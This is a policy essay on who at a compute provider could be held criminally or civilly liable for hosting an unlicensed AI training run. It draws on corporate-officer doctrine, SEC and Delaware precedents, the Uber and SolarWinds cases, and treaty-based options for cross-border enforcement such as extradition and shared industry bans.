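Board members appoint the chief executive and approve her budget, but a board that meets every three months may not meet during a 29-day run. Each director can also say that the decision was collective, as British bankers did after 2008. It makes more sense to hold directors responsible for whether the provider has a system of checks than for how anyone handled a particular customer.

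### What a specialist knows

If liability depended on power alone, the people with the most power could protect themselves by learning as little as possible. A named specialist can't plead ignorance, because finding out is her job. She knows what a licence looks like, which documents people forge and what the licensing body expects. Regulators depend on this knowledge, and the New York City Bar Association itself says regulators would be stretched too thin without compliance officers.

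A specialist may still know less than her colleagues. Prosecutors say the defendants in the Super Micro case set out to deceive the company's compliance staff, and in the shell-company example the head of infrastructure has the traffic records. It would therefore be fair to hold the specialist liable only on the basis of facts she had or should have asked for.

Charging the compliance officer could also make her a scapegoat. The National Society of Compliance Professionals argues that charging an officer who did nothing dishonest shifts responsibility away from management and could make other staff care less about the rules. Managers who denied the compliance department resources would even benefit from the charge. Tehrani reports Thomas Haider's claim that MoneyGram's management overruled him when he supported closing the fraudulent outlets. The government maintained that he had the final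 say, so his case shows how hard it can be to establish who had the power to close them.

Giving the compliance officer the right to demand a suspension, as in the responsibilities map above, would avoid some of this dispute. The chief executive could still threaten to sack her for using that right, so the law would also have to protect her from dismissal and require the provider to report any reversed suspension, which would make it easy to identify who reversed it.

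### Convicted without knowing

The responsible corporate officer doctrine in American food and drug law bases liability almost entirely on a manager's power to prevent an offence. Under it, a court can convict a manager of an offence that someone else at the company committed. As Slabe (2026) explains in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, the manager need not have known about the offence, but can defend himself by showing that he was powerless to prevent it.

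The doctrine began with the prosecution of Joseph Dotterweich, who ran a small drug distributor in Buffalo. It bought drugs from manufacturers and sold them under its own label, and some were mislabelled or too weak. The jury convicted him but could not agree about the company. In 1943 the Supreme Court upheld his conviction, five to four. The majority accepted that this could be hard on an individual, but thought managers were better placed than the public to guard against bad drugs.

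John Park was the chief executive of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors found rodents in its Baltimore warehouse in 1971, and the government wrote to Park about the problem. A second inspection in 1972 found signs of rodents again. Park said he had left the problem to subordinates he trusted. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction in 1975, and he paid a fine of $250.

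Park had received a warning, so his conviction was less harsh than the rule it established. The same is roughly true of the more recent DeCoster case. In 2016 a federal appeals court upheld three-month jail sentences for Austin and Peter DeCoster, who ran an Iowa company whose eggs had given thousands of people salmonella. Prosecutors did not claim that the two men knew the eggs were contaminated. But one of the two judges in the majority emphasised that the DeCosters had been negligent, and would not have based the sentences on their positions in the company alone.

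Under a similar rule for AI training, a prosecutor would have to prove that the run took place without a licence and that the defendant had the authority to prevent or stop it. The head of infrastructure and the chief executive would both have that authority. The compliance officer would have it only if she could suspend or refuse customers herself. It would not matter that she knew one of the two crucial facts and the head of infrastructure knew the other.

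The rule would suit light penalties best. Slabe notes that the Supreme Court has largely confined criminal liability without fault to public-welfare and regulatory offences with modest penalties, and that it presumes prosecutors must prove fault when penalties and stigma are severe. A first offence under the food and drug law carries up to a year in prison, far less than the 20 years in the American superintelligence bills.

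The larger problem with the responsible corporate officer doctrine is that a manager who did every required check could still be guilty if a court thought more vigilance would have exposed the customers. In the earlier calculation, protecting officers who had done the required checks raised the compliance officer's refusal threshold from 0.2% to 2%. The doctrine would remove that protection, so managers would probably refuse more honest start-ups.

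### When the SEC charges compliance officers

The SEC, the stock-market regulator, takes almost the opposite approach to compliance officers. Grewal (2023), in *Remarks at New York City Bar Association Compliance Institute*, spoke as the SEC's head of enforcement, though not necessarily for the Commission. According to the New York City Bar Association's *SEC Enforcement Chief Remarks at the NYCBA Compliance Institute*, he described three situations in which the SEC typically charges compliance staff:

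- They took part in misconduct unrelated to their compliance work.
- They misled regulators.
- There was a "wholesale failure" to carry out their compliance responsibilities.

One of Grewal's predecessors, Andrew Ceresney, had listed much the same situations in 2015. Grewal said the SEC had no interest in pursuing people who did their work in good faith and made reasonable inquiries. Only a handful of the more than 1,000 standalone cases since he took over involved compliance officers.

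Officers worry most about the phrase "wholesale failure" because nobody has defined it. Akin Gump's *SEC Director of Enforcement Announces a New Paradigm for Assessing Compliance Efforts* calls the phrase "amorphous" and criticizes Grewal for not clarifying it. Crowell & Moring's *CCO Enforcement Actions the Rare Exception* says a wholesale failure includes not making basic inquiries.

On an ordinary reading, the standard would protect from liability a compliance officer who checked 200 large customers and missed the common owner in three files, but not one who had never looked up a single licence. It is more lenient than negligence because one careless mistake is not enough. It does not require proof that the officer knew she was doing badly, although in an extreme case she would probably know.

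The New York City Bar Association wants the SEC to commit itself in writing to a narrower version. Before charging a wholesale failure, the SEC would have to conclude that the officer:

- made no good-faith effort;
- failed at something central to the compliance programme, and at a specific duty on which the SEC had already issued rules or guidance;
- let the problem persist or passed up several chances to fix it;
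- made matters worse in some other way, for instance by ignoring an earlier warning from the SEC.

Under the association's factors, an officer charged with helping a fraud through her compliance work would still need to have "added value" to it, for example by helping the culprits avoid detection. A lack of resources, authority or access to senior management would count in her favour, as would disclosing the problem and cooperating. The factors, which the association drew up with trade bodies for the securities and private-equity industries, would not bind the SEC.

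The association's main argument is that fear of these charges may lead compliance officers to leave for consulting or legal jobs, or to stay but avoid the difficult decisions in which regulators most want them involved. It therefore wants the SEC to set a slightly higher standard for charging compliance officers than for charging businesspeople. It cites a 2015 case in which the SEC charged a compliance officer at BlackRock, the investment company, who had attended several meetings about a conflict of interest and consulted outside lawyers.

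Two of the association's conditions would work badly for AI training. One requires the failure to have persisted, but a 29-day run leaves little time for that, so the SEC's equivalent would have to look at how the officer treated earlier customers. The other, requiring earlier guidance, would excuse most failures in the first years of a new licensing law, when a single unlicensed run might do the most damage. The licensing body could avoid this by publishing a short list of compulsory checks before the law took effect.

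The National Society of Compliance Professionals supports that framework but considers it incomplete because it focuses on the officer and not on the managers around her. The Society proposes that regulators ask nine questions, four about management and five about the officer, and treat a "yes" to any of them as a reason not to charge her. The questions include whether management denied her the authority to affect the violation, whether she reported it to management and whether she reasonably relied on information from others.

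The questions about authority and reporting would protect a compliance officer whom the sales department had overruled. A legislature would do better to leave out the question of whether management had the opportunity to review the relevant policies. The answer will be "yes" at almost any company with a functioning management, including one where the compliance officer did nothing useful for years.

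### The duty to pass bad news upwards

Neither framework covers the head of infrastructure or the chief executive, but Delaware company law does if the provider is incorporated there. Since 1996, Delaware courts have held that directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting legal risks, and must not deliberately ignore the warnings it produces. In 2019, the Delaware Supreme Court let shareholders sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose products had killed three people. The shareholders alleged that the board had no system of its own for monitoring food safety.

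In January 2023 a Delaware judge, Travis Laster, ruled that officers have a similar duty. Shareholders of McDonald's had sued David Fairhurst, its former head of human resources, for allegedly ignoring signs of widespread sexual harassment. Laster held that officers must gather information about their own areas and report serious warning signs upwards. The chief executive and the chief compliance officer usually have company-wide duties. Other officers mainly answer for their own departments, although they might have to report an especially glaring problem elsewhere.

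This duty fits the shell-company example well, because the evidence is split between two departments and someone has to pass it on. A head of infrastructure who sees heavy traffic between three unrelated customers cannot excuse his silence by saying that customer identity is a matter for compliance. The salesperson has no such duty unless he is an officer of the company.

However, shareholders must prove bad faith, meaning the officer knew he was neglecting his duty. An officer who honestly thought the traffic was innocent would win. An officer who loses owes damages to the company, not a fine to the state, so shareholders have little reason to sue if the company earned $14 million from the run and nobody found out.

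Even in the McDonald's case, no defendant paid damages. In March 2023 Laster dismissed the claims against the directors, who had responded to the harassment problem. He also dismissed the case against Fairhurst, because the decision to sue him belonged to the board. Delaware's oversight duty is therefore useful mostly as a description of what an officer should do, and a licensing law could set its own penalties for breaching it.

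### Joseph Sullivan's cover-up at Uber

Prosecutors have won a conviction against a senior manager at a technology company, but for hiding a failure, not for allowing it. Joseph Sullivan, a former federal prosecutor, became chief security officer of the taxi app Uber in 2015. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, was already investigating a 2014 data breach at Uber. Sullivan gave evidence to the FTC about how Uber encrypted its data.

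In October 2016 hackers broke in again in much the same way and downloaded the unencrypted names and driving-licence numbers of about 600,000 people. According to the appeal court's opinion, reprinted in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Appendix to the Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), Sullivan and his colleagues tracked down the hackers and paid them $100,000 through a programme that rewards honest researchers for finding security flaws. In return, the hackers signed a non-disclosure agreement that described the break-in as research.

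Nobody told the FTC about the breach, and Sullivan even approved new statements to the agency that Uber's data was encrypted. When Uber hired a new chief executive in 2017, Sullivan falsely told him that the hackers had downloaded nothing. The chief executive found out the truth, fired Sullivan and disclosed the breach.

In October 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of misprision, which means concealing a known felony. He received three years' probation and a $50,000 fine (U.S. Department of Justice, *Former Chief Security Officer Of Uber Sentenced To Three Years’ Probation*). Prosecutors had sought 15 months in prison to deter other executives (Dark Reading, *Ex-Uber CISO Requests a New, 'Fair' Trial*, 2024). An appeals court upheld the convictions in 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2026 (MLex, *Former Uber security officer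 denied US high court review of conviction*).

Sullivan argued that he had no personal duty to tell the FTC anything. The appeal court found this irrelevant because Uber had such a duty and he had caused it to stay silent. The same reasoning would apply to a head of infrastructure who discovers the joint run on day 20 and deletes the traffic records to keep them from an official investigation, even if only the provider has to report to the licensing body.

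The Sullivan case provides no basis for holding an honest manager liable for failing to stop an attack. It also illustrates the problem of choosing one person to hold liable. Sullivan told Travis Kalanick, Uber's chief executive at the time of the breach, that the hackers had signed the agreement, but prosecutors never charged Kalanick.

### Timothy Brown and the SolarWinds controls

The SEC tried to go further with Timothy Brown, the chief information security officer of SolarWinds, a Texas software company. In 2020 it emerged that hackers had hidden malicious code in a SolarWinds software update and used it to enter the networks of government agencies and large companies. In October 2023 the SEC sued SolarWinds and Brown, alleging that they had misled investors about security at the company and that the company's controls were inadequate.

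A federal judge threw out most of the case in July 2024 but let a narrow fraud claim over certain security statements proceed against Brown, as Parker Poe explains in *Key Takeaways for Companies After SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark SolarWinds Enforcement Action* (2025). The SEC had based its claim about controls on a law that requires companies to keep internal accounting controls, but the judge ruled that this law covers financial accounting, not cybersecurity in general.

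The parties told the court in July 2025 that they had agreed to settle in principle, but on 20 November 2025 the SEC dropped the whole case. The SEC's announcement, *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025), says that the dismissal is "with prejudice", so the SEC cannot bring the same claims again. It also says that the dismissal does not necessarily reflect the SEC's position on any other case. McGuireWoods' *SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark Enforcement Action Against SolarWinds and Its CISO* (2025) notes that the SEC did not explain what had changed since July. Brown paid no penalty, and no court decided whether he had misled anyone.

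A prosecutor would have the same difficulty if a licensing law merely required providers to keep adequate controls. The law would need to specify that those controls include comparing customers' owners and looking for traffic between accounts. The fraud claim that survived is easier to apply to compute providers. If a provider advertised that it verified every large customer, and its head of infrastructure approved that statement knowing that nobody read the alerts, he could be liable for the false statement even if the law created no new duty.

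Security industry leaders also feared that the SEC would use honest internal risk assessments as evidence against the people who wrote them, according to American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit*. An engineer's note about suspicious traffic could be used the same way, so a licensing law should treat a prompt written warning as a defence for its author.

### Punishing only the company

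If the law charged only the company, it would not need to specify which person is liable. Darryl Slabe, a lawyer who studies liability for advanced AI, proposes a corporate crime of failing to prevent harm by an AI system. The prosecution would have to prove that the system caused harm above a legal threshold and that the company had developed and deployed it. The company would avoid conviction by proving that it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence.

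Slabe models his proposal on the British offence of failing to prevent fraud, which took effect in September 2025. A large organisation is guilty if an employee or other associate commits fraud intending to benefit it, unless it had reasonable procedures to prevent this. He calls his own version a negligence offence in substance, with the burden of proof reversed. He rejects strict criminal liability because it would convict careful companies along with careless ones and weaken the condemnation that a conviction expresses.

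A compute provider does not develop or deploy its customers' models, so Slabe's offence would not cover it. A legislature could create a parallel offence of hosting an unlicensed run without reasonable precautions. The best argument for this offence is that it would solve the problem of divided knowledge, because a jury would only have to ask why the provider never compared its customer files with its traffic records.

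American courts have occasionally reached a similar result under existing law. The Bank of New England failed to report cash withdrawals that a customer had split among several cheques, each under $10,000. In 1987 an appeal court upheld the bank's conviction and ruled that the jury could add together what different employees knew. But the government also had to prove that the bank acted wilfully, which Slabe's approach would not require.

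Reversing the burden of proof is also easier to justify for a company than for a person who might go to prison. The provider has the records and can show what precautions it took. If it is convicted, a court could put it on probation and supervise a new compliance programme, which would probably do more to prevent another unlicensed run than suspending one officer.

The usual objection to corporate fines, that managers escape punishment, has some support. In 2017 Rolls-Royce agreed to pay almost £500 million in Britain to settle charges that included failing to prevent bribery. Two years later, prosecutors closed their investigation of individuals without charging anyone. Slabe concedes that offences like the one he proposes rarely lead to convictions, but says their purpose is to change how companies treat risk. He helped to introduce Australian laws under which an officer can go to prison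 for up to 25 years over a negligent workplace death, so he does not object to personal liability in general.

A corporate offence is weakest against a small chip host that cannot pay a large fine and can close and reopen under another name. The British fraud offence exempts small organisations. It also covers only fraud by people who act for the company, so making a provider liable for a customer who deceived it would extend the offence considerably.

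A corporate offence would not fully protect the compliance officer either. The New York City Bar Association observes that any enforcement case against an employer badly damages her job prospects. The provider could also sack her to show the court that it had reformed.

### The four people under two sets of facts

Suppose first that people ignored warnings. On day six, an engineer writes to the head of infrastructure that three customers are exchanging huge amounts of data. The head of infrastructure forwards the message to compliance but leaves the machines running. The compliance officer finds the same owner's name in all three files. On day ten she asks the chief executive in writing to suspend the accounts, which she has no power to do herself.

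The salesperson knows that one unlicensed developer is behind all three companies, but assures the chief executive that they are only partners. She sides with him, which keeps about $9 million in rent for the remaining 19 days. She then declares in a signed return to the licensing body that the provider does not suspect any customer.

In the second version, the developer uses three negotiators and expertly forged ownership papers to deceive the provider. It also disguises the traffic between the accounts, although this slows the run. The provider has a sensible system of checks, all four people do their jobs with ordinary care, and nobody receives a warning.

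The table assumes that the licensing law adopts each standard in turn and makes unlicensed training a crime.

| Standard | Liable if warnings were ignored | Liable if the deception was good |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary complicity: knowingly helping the developer | Salesperson | Nobody |
| Responsible corporate officer doctrine | Chief executive and head of infrastructure, because both could have stopped the run | Possibly the same two, unless even extraordinary care would have failed |
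| SEC staff's three situations, for compliance officers only | Not the compliance officer, who investigated and reported | Not the compliance officer |
| New York City Bar Association and National Society of Compliance Professionals frameworks, for compliance officers only | Not the compliance officer, who lacked the power to suspend accounts | Not the compliance officer |
| Delaware oversight duty | Chief executive, if shareholders prove bad faith; probably not the head of infrastructure, who passed on the warning | Nobody |
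| UK reasonable-steps test | Chief executive; also the head of infrastructure if cutting off customers was his responsibility | Nobody |
| Concealment or false statements, as alleged against Sullivan and Brown | Chief executive, for the false return; salesperson, if he also lied to officials | Nobody |
| Failure to prevent, company only | The provider, but none of the four | Probably nobody, because the provider can prove reasonable precautions |

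The law doesn't need a severe fault standard to hold the chief executive liable when she ignored warnings. Keeping the run going after a written warning was reckless. The compliance officer avoids liability because of the message she sent on day ten. If she had found the common owner and told nobody, she would fail the reasonable-steps test, and she would also breach the Delaware duty if she knew she should have reported it. The SEC's staff might still not call one such lapse a wholesale failure.

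The standards differ most in a third case, where there was no warning because nobody had looked for one. The head of infrastructure never searched for traffic between accounts, and the compliance officer never compared the three files. Neither would be liable under a recklessness rule, though both could be under the reasonable-steps test. Each would then say that the other's check would have caught the customers sooner. A failure-to-prevent offence would make the provider liable for both omissions, so prosecutors would not have to decide which employee was more to blame.

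## Can individuals be reached when the provider is abroad?

All of these standards assume that the defendant lives where the prosecutor's police can arrest her. An international licensing system for AI training would have no police force. Treaties bind governments, so punishing a compute provider's manager would require a national law. If no country with power over her has passed such a law, or if the law doesn't cover conduct abroad, it may be impossible to prosecute her.

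Providers can easily spread their operations across several countries. Suppose the 10,000 chips in the shell-company example are in Malaysia, the provider's parent company is in Singapore, and the salesperson and the three managers work in Dubai. The compliance officer is British. Malaysia, Singapore and Britain have joined the agreement and passed licensing laws, but the United Arab Emirates (UAE) has not.

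| Country | What is there | What it can do on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | The chips and the technicians | Stop the run, seize the machines and charge the four people, but not arrest them |
| Singapore | The parent company and its bank accounts | Fine the company and bar its directors |
| UAE | The four people | Arrest them, but hosting the run is not a crime there |
| Britain | Nothing, except that the compliance officer is a citizen | Prosecute her if British law covers its nationals abroad, once she comes home |

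### What treaties require of national law

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, solves part of this problem. Article VII, which the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site reproduces, requires each member to prohibit people and companies on its territory from doing anything the treaty forbids states to do, and to enact criminal laws against it. Members must also apply those laws to their own nationals anywhere in the world, though this duty covers only individuals, not companies. They must also give one another legal assistance.

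A similar clause in a licensing agreement would require Britain to extend its law to the compliance officer in Dubai. But Article VII doesn't specify a fault standard or a sentence, so each country would choose its own. A standard that required proof of intent would let almost everyone at the provider escape liability.

The Netherlands has punished a supplier in roughly this position. Frans van Anraat, a Dutch trader, sold Saddam Hussein's Iraq a key ingredient of mustard gas in the 1980s. Italian police arrested him in 1989 at the request of the United States, but he fled to Iraq and stayed until the 2003 invasion. After he returned home, a Dutch court convicted him in 2005 of complicity in war crimes and sentenced him to 15 years, and an appeal court increased the sentence. The prosecutors relied on the law of war because his sales came before the Chemical Weapons Convention. They also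 needed him to come home and had to show that he knew what the chemicals were for.

The 1999 convention on terrorist financing is closer to a compute provider's work, because it deals with a service that customers can abuse. It requires states to criminalize intentionally or knowingly providing or collecting money for terrorism. Under Article 5, a company must also be liable when someone who manages or controls it commits that crime in that role, and the individual remains liable too. Article 18 requires states to make banks identify their customers and report suspicious transactions, but it does not require personal penalties for doing this badly.

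An agreement that copied this design would require states to prosecute a salesperson who knew about the three shell companies, but would let each state decide whether to penalize a careless compliance officer. It would also allow a state to excuse the company from liability if each of the four people knew only some of the facts and nobody committed a crime, because Article 5 makes the company's liability depend on a manager's crime.

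Governments have been slow to pass the laws they promised under the chemical weapons treaty. In an early review, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty, judged only 26 national laws comprehensive enough, and only 18 of those covered nationals abroad. By July 2012, the OPCW counted 132 member states with penalties but only 116 that covered nationals abroad, so at least 16 had penalties that applied only within their borders.

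OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025) reports that 130 of the 193 members, or 67%, have all the basic measures, including penalties and coverage of nationals abroad. Another 36 have some of them. The remaining 27 have either passed no law or not told the organisation about one, and only nine of those answered its latest request for an update. The OPCW (2024) had counted 128 members with all the measures a year earlier, and at that rate of two a year, the other 63 would need more than 30 years.

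Governments reported these figures themselves, and the figures do not show whether anyone enforces the laws. Even a few missing laws could matter a great deal for AI, because a provider can choose where to build. It could look for a country that has joined the agreement, and can therefore buy chips, but has not made hosting an unlicensed run a crime.

### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft

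The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that warns of human extinction from AI, has published one of the most detailed draft agreements. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre.

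These limits are much stricter than a licence that starts at 10^25 FLOP. The run in the shell-company example would cross the upper limit on its third day. Splitting the work among three customers would not avoid this, because each share would still be more than three times the limit.

Each member would have 120 days to move every cluster larger than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, into facilities it had declared to the coalition. MIRI's *Summary* compares a cluster of that size to one at a well-funded university lab. Private companies could still own the chips, but inspectors would monitor them continuously, and the operator might have to declare what they were running. The coalition could rerun declared jobs to check those declarations. If it could not verify how a facility was using its chips, the operator would have to switch them off.

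The draft would require each member to have an agency that imposes penalties heavy enough to deter researchers and organisations from forbidden research, and to change its laws if necessary. Scher and colleagues cite the fines and prison terms in the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 as a precedent. They also suggest that governments explore treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

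The draft also covers work that crosses borders. It forbids members to assist banned research in a long list of ways, including hosting it. Its notes give the example of a company in one country that hires someone in a second to operate chips in a third. Each of the three governments would be responsible for stopping its part of the work. However, the clause covers research but not training runs, and it does not specify what should happen to the people involved.

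Members must not permit anyone in their jurisdiction to exceed the limits on training runs, but no article requires them to penalize the managers of a facility that hosts a forbidden run. The draft also sets no penalty for a manager who signs a false declaration of workloads. It does not require members to prosecute their nationals for acts abroad or to extradite anyone, although it borrows several other provisions from the Chemical Weapons Convention. It mentions data centre workers mainly as possible whistleblowers, whom members must protect from retaliation.

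The omission is understandable, because inspectors beside the machines can stop a run without punishing anybody. It would be more serious in a licensing scheme that relied on providers to check their own customers. A paragraph modelled on Article VII would fill most of the gap and would be a small addition to the agreement. Scher and colleagues concede that governments do not yet have the political will for the agreement itself.

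### The arrest of Meng Wanzhou

On 1 December 2018, Canadian police arrested Meng Wanzhou, the finance chief of the Chinese telecoms equipment maker Huawei, at Vancouver airport. She was changing planes on her way from Hong Kong to Mexico. The United States had asked for her arrest on fraud charges.

American prosecutors accused her of misleading HSBC, a British bank, at a meeting in Hong Kong in 2013. They said she had hidden Huawei's control of Skycom, which did business in Iran, and so put the bank at risk of breaking American sanctions. The executive, the bank and the meeting were all outside the United States. American jurisdiction rested largely on dollar payments that passed through the country's banking system.

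Canada could extradite Meng only if her alleged conduct would also have been a crime there, a requirement called double criminality. Her lawyers argued that it would not have been, because Canada had lifted comparable sanctions on Iran. In May 2020 Judge Heather Holmes rejected this argument because the essence of the charge was lying to a bank, which is fraud in Canada too.

The ruling matters for AI because many countries will not license training runs, and hosting an unlicensed run has no obvious equivalent in ordinary criminal law, while lying to the authorities does. A prosecutor pursuing the chief executive who ignored the warnings in the shell-company example might therefore do better to charge her with signing the false return than with hosting the run.

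Nine days after Meng's arrest, China detained two Canadians, the former diplomat Michael Kovrig and the businessman Michael Spavor, and accused them of endangering its security. It also restricted imports of Canadian canola seed. Chinese officials denied retaliating. Meng was on bail in Vancouver with an electronic ankle tag while the two men were in Chinese jails. In August 2021 a Chinese court sentenced Spavor to 11 years for spying.

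The United States settled with Meng on 24 September 2021. She pleaded not guilty but accepted a statement of facts saying that she had made untrue statements to the bank. Prosecutors agreed to drop the charges after a period of good behaviour, and did so in December 2022. She paid no fine and flew home on the day of the settlement. Kovrig and Spavor left China within hours, after more than 1,000 days in custody.

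An executive can therefore be at risk in any country that has an extradition treaty with the prosecutor's country. If Malaysia charged the chief executive in Dubai, she would have to consider the risk of arrest before every foreign meeting and stopover, a real burden for someone who runs an international business. But Canada suffered serious consequences for making an arrest in another country's case, as did two men who had nothing to do with Huawei. A small country might well find a reason not to arrest an American or Chinese executive over a training run.

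The process was also extremely slow. Meng's extradition case lasted 1,028 days without reaching a decision.

### A manager who lives near the chips

Malaysia could avoid the need for extradition by licensing a data centre only if the provider names a manager who lives in the country and is responsible for what the centre hosts. Since 2021, India has similarly required each large social media company to appoint a chief compliance officer who lives in India and can be personally liable if the company neglects its duties over unlawful content.

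Suppose the resident manager in Malaysia can disconnect any customer and receives a copy of the engineer's warning on day six. When the chief executive decides on day ten to keep the run going, the resident manager must choose between disobeying the chief executive and facing the Malaysian police. The manager would probably stop the run. Without a resident manager, Malaysia would have to find the run on its own before it could seize the machines.

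A provider could get around the rule by giving the title to a junior employee with no authority. The licensing body could reject anyone who lacks the power to suspend customers, and could test that power by ordering the employee, without notice, to disconnect a dummy account within an hour.

A government might also threaten a resident manager to get something from the company that the licence doesn't require. In August 2024 the social network X closed its Brazilian office, saying that a Supreme Court judge had threatened its legal representative with arrest in a dispute over blocking accounts. The judge then had X blocked across Brazil until it named a new representative, complied with his orders and paid its fines, which took until October. A compute provider would find it harder to leave, because its chips are in the country. The agreement should therefore limit the resident manager's liability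 to duties under the licence.

### Extradite or prosecute

The terrorist-financing convention requires a member that finds a suspect on its territory to extradite the person or refer the case to its own prosecutors, wherever the crime took place. The rule also covers countries that refuse to extradite their own citizens, such as China. If the UAE joined a licensing agreement with the same rule, it would have to send the chief executive to Malaysia or consider prosecuting her in Dubai. To prosecute her, it would need the traffic records from Malaysia and the company's files from Singapore, so the duty would be of little use without legal assistance from those countries.

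A government can also use the option to prosecute as a way to protect a suspect. After American and Scottish prosecutors charged two Libyans in 1991 with the Lockerbie airliner bombing, Libya invoked a similar clause in an aviation treaty and insisted on handling the case itself. It did not surrender the men until 1999, after years of United Nations sanctions, and Scottish judges then tried them in the Netherlands.

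Extradition is normally available only for crimes that carry at least a year in prison, so it would not help a regulator fine the compliance officer for missing the common owner. It probably shouldn't, since holding someone abroad for months over a careless mistake would be disproportionate. For the chief executive and the salesperson, the agreement would need a common definition of the crime, such as knowingly or recklessly hosting an unlicensed run, so that double criminality did not have to be argued in every case.

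If the UAE stayed outside the agreement, Malaysia would have to wait for the chief executive to travel or give herself up, as Binance's founder did when he flew from the UAE to Seattle to plead guilty.

### Bans that apply in every member state

An industry ban does not require an arrest. But if only Malaysia banned the compliance officer, she could take a similar job in Singapore. The earlier calculations assumed that a ten-year ban would cost her $1.5 million in pay. If the Singapore job paid only $20,000 a year less, the ban would cost her $200,000. With a 50% chance of detection, the threat of the ban would then justify only $600 of extra checking a year, compared with $4,500 if every member recognised it.

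The World Bank and four regional development banks have had an arrangement like this since 2010. If one of them bans a company or a person for fraud or corruption, the others generally apply the ban too, provided it is public and lasts more than a year. Each bank can opt out of a particular case. European Union law is weaker because it allows, but does not require, a member state to reject someone as a company director if another member state has disqualified them.

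Under a licensing agreement, member countries could keep a shared list of banned people and refuse to license any provider that gave one of them a senior job. Some governments might try to list the executives of foreign competitors, so members could recognise only bans that followed a fair hearing and could be appealed to a panel from other countries. A ban is less provocative than an arrest, so small countries should be more willing to enforce one against a powerful country's executives.

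The chief executive could still run a data centre in a country outside the agreement. But under MIRI's draft, members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to such countries, so her business would depend on smuggled or ageing chips. A ban that members recognised would therefore damage her career almost everywhere.

### State-owned hosts and officials

Some compute providers may belong to governments, but this does not automatically protect their managers from prosecution abroad. In March 2017 American agents arrested Mehmet Hakan Atilla, deputy general manager of Turkey's state-owned Halkbank, in New York. A jury convicted him of helping Iran evade sanctions, and he was sentenced to 32 months in prison. After he returned home, Turkey put him in charge of the Istanbul stock exchange. In 2023 the US Supreme Court ruled that the main American law on state immunity did not protect the bank itself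 from criminal charges.

Serving presidents, prime ministers and foreign ministers are protected from foreign arrest warrants. The International Court of Justice ruled in 2002 that Belgium had broken international law by issuing one for the Democratic Republic of Congo's serving foreign minister. Lower officials are generally immune abroad for acts they carried out on behalf of the state, although lawyers disagree about exceptions for the gravest crimes. A general who ran a military data centre and hosted a secret training run on orders would probably be safe from foreign courts.

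An agreement could require members to waive immunity for managers of state-owned companies that rent computing to customers, since renting computing is ordinary business. Governments are unlikely to agree to waive immunity for their armed forces. Prosecuting officials for crimes against humanity, as Scher and colleagues suggest, would also be difficult, because neither the United States nor China belongs to the International Criminal Court.

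Other countries would then have to act against the state. In MIRI's draft, the coalition's Executive Council can demand closer monitoring, make a member give up chips or call for sanctions. But the council starts with two members, the United States and China, and decides by consensus, so it could not punish either of them unless that country agreed. Other countries would also first need to find out about the run, and the technicians inside the data centre may be the only people able to tell them. The draft would require members to offer those technicians and their families asylum.
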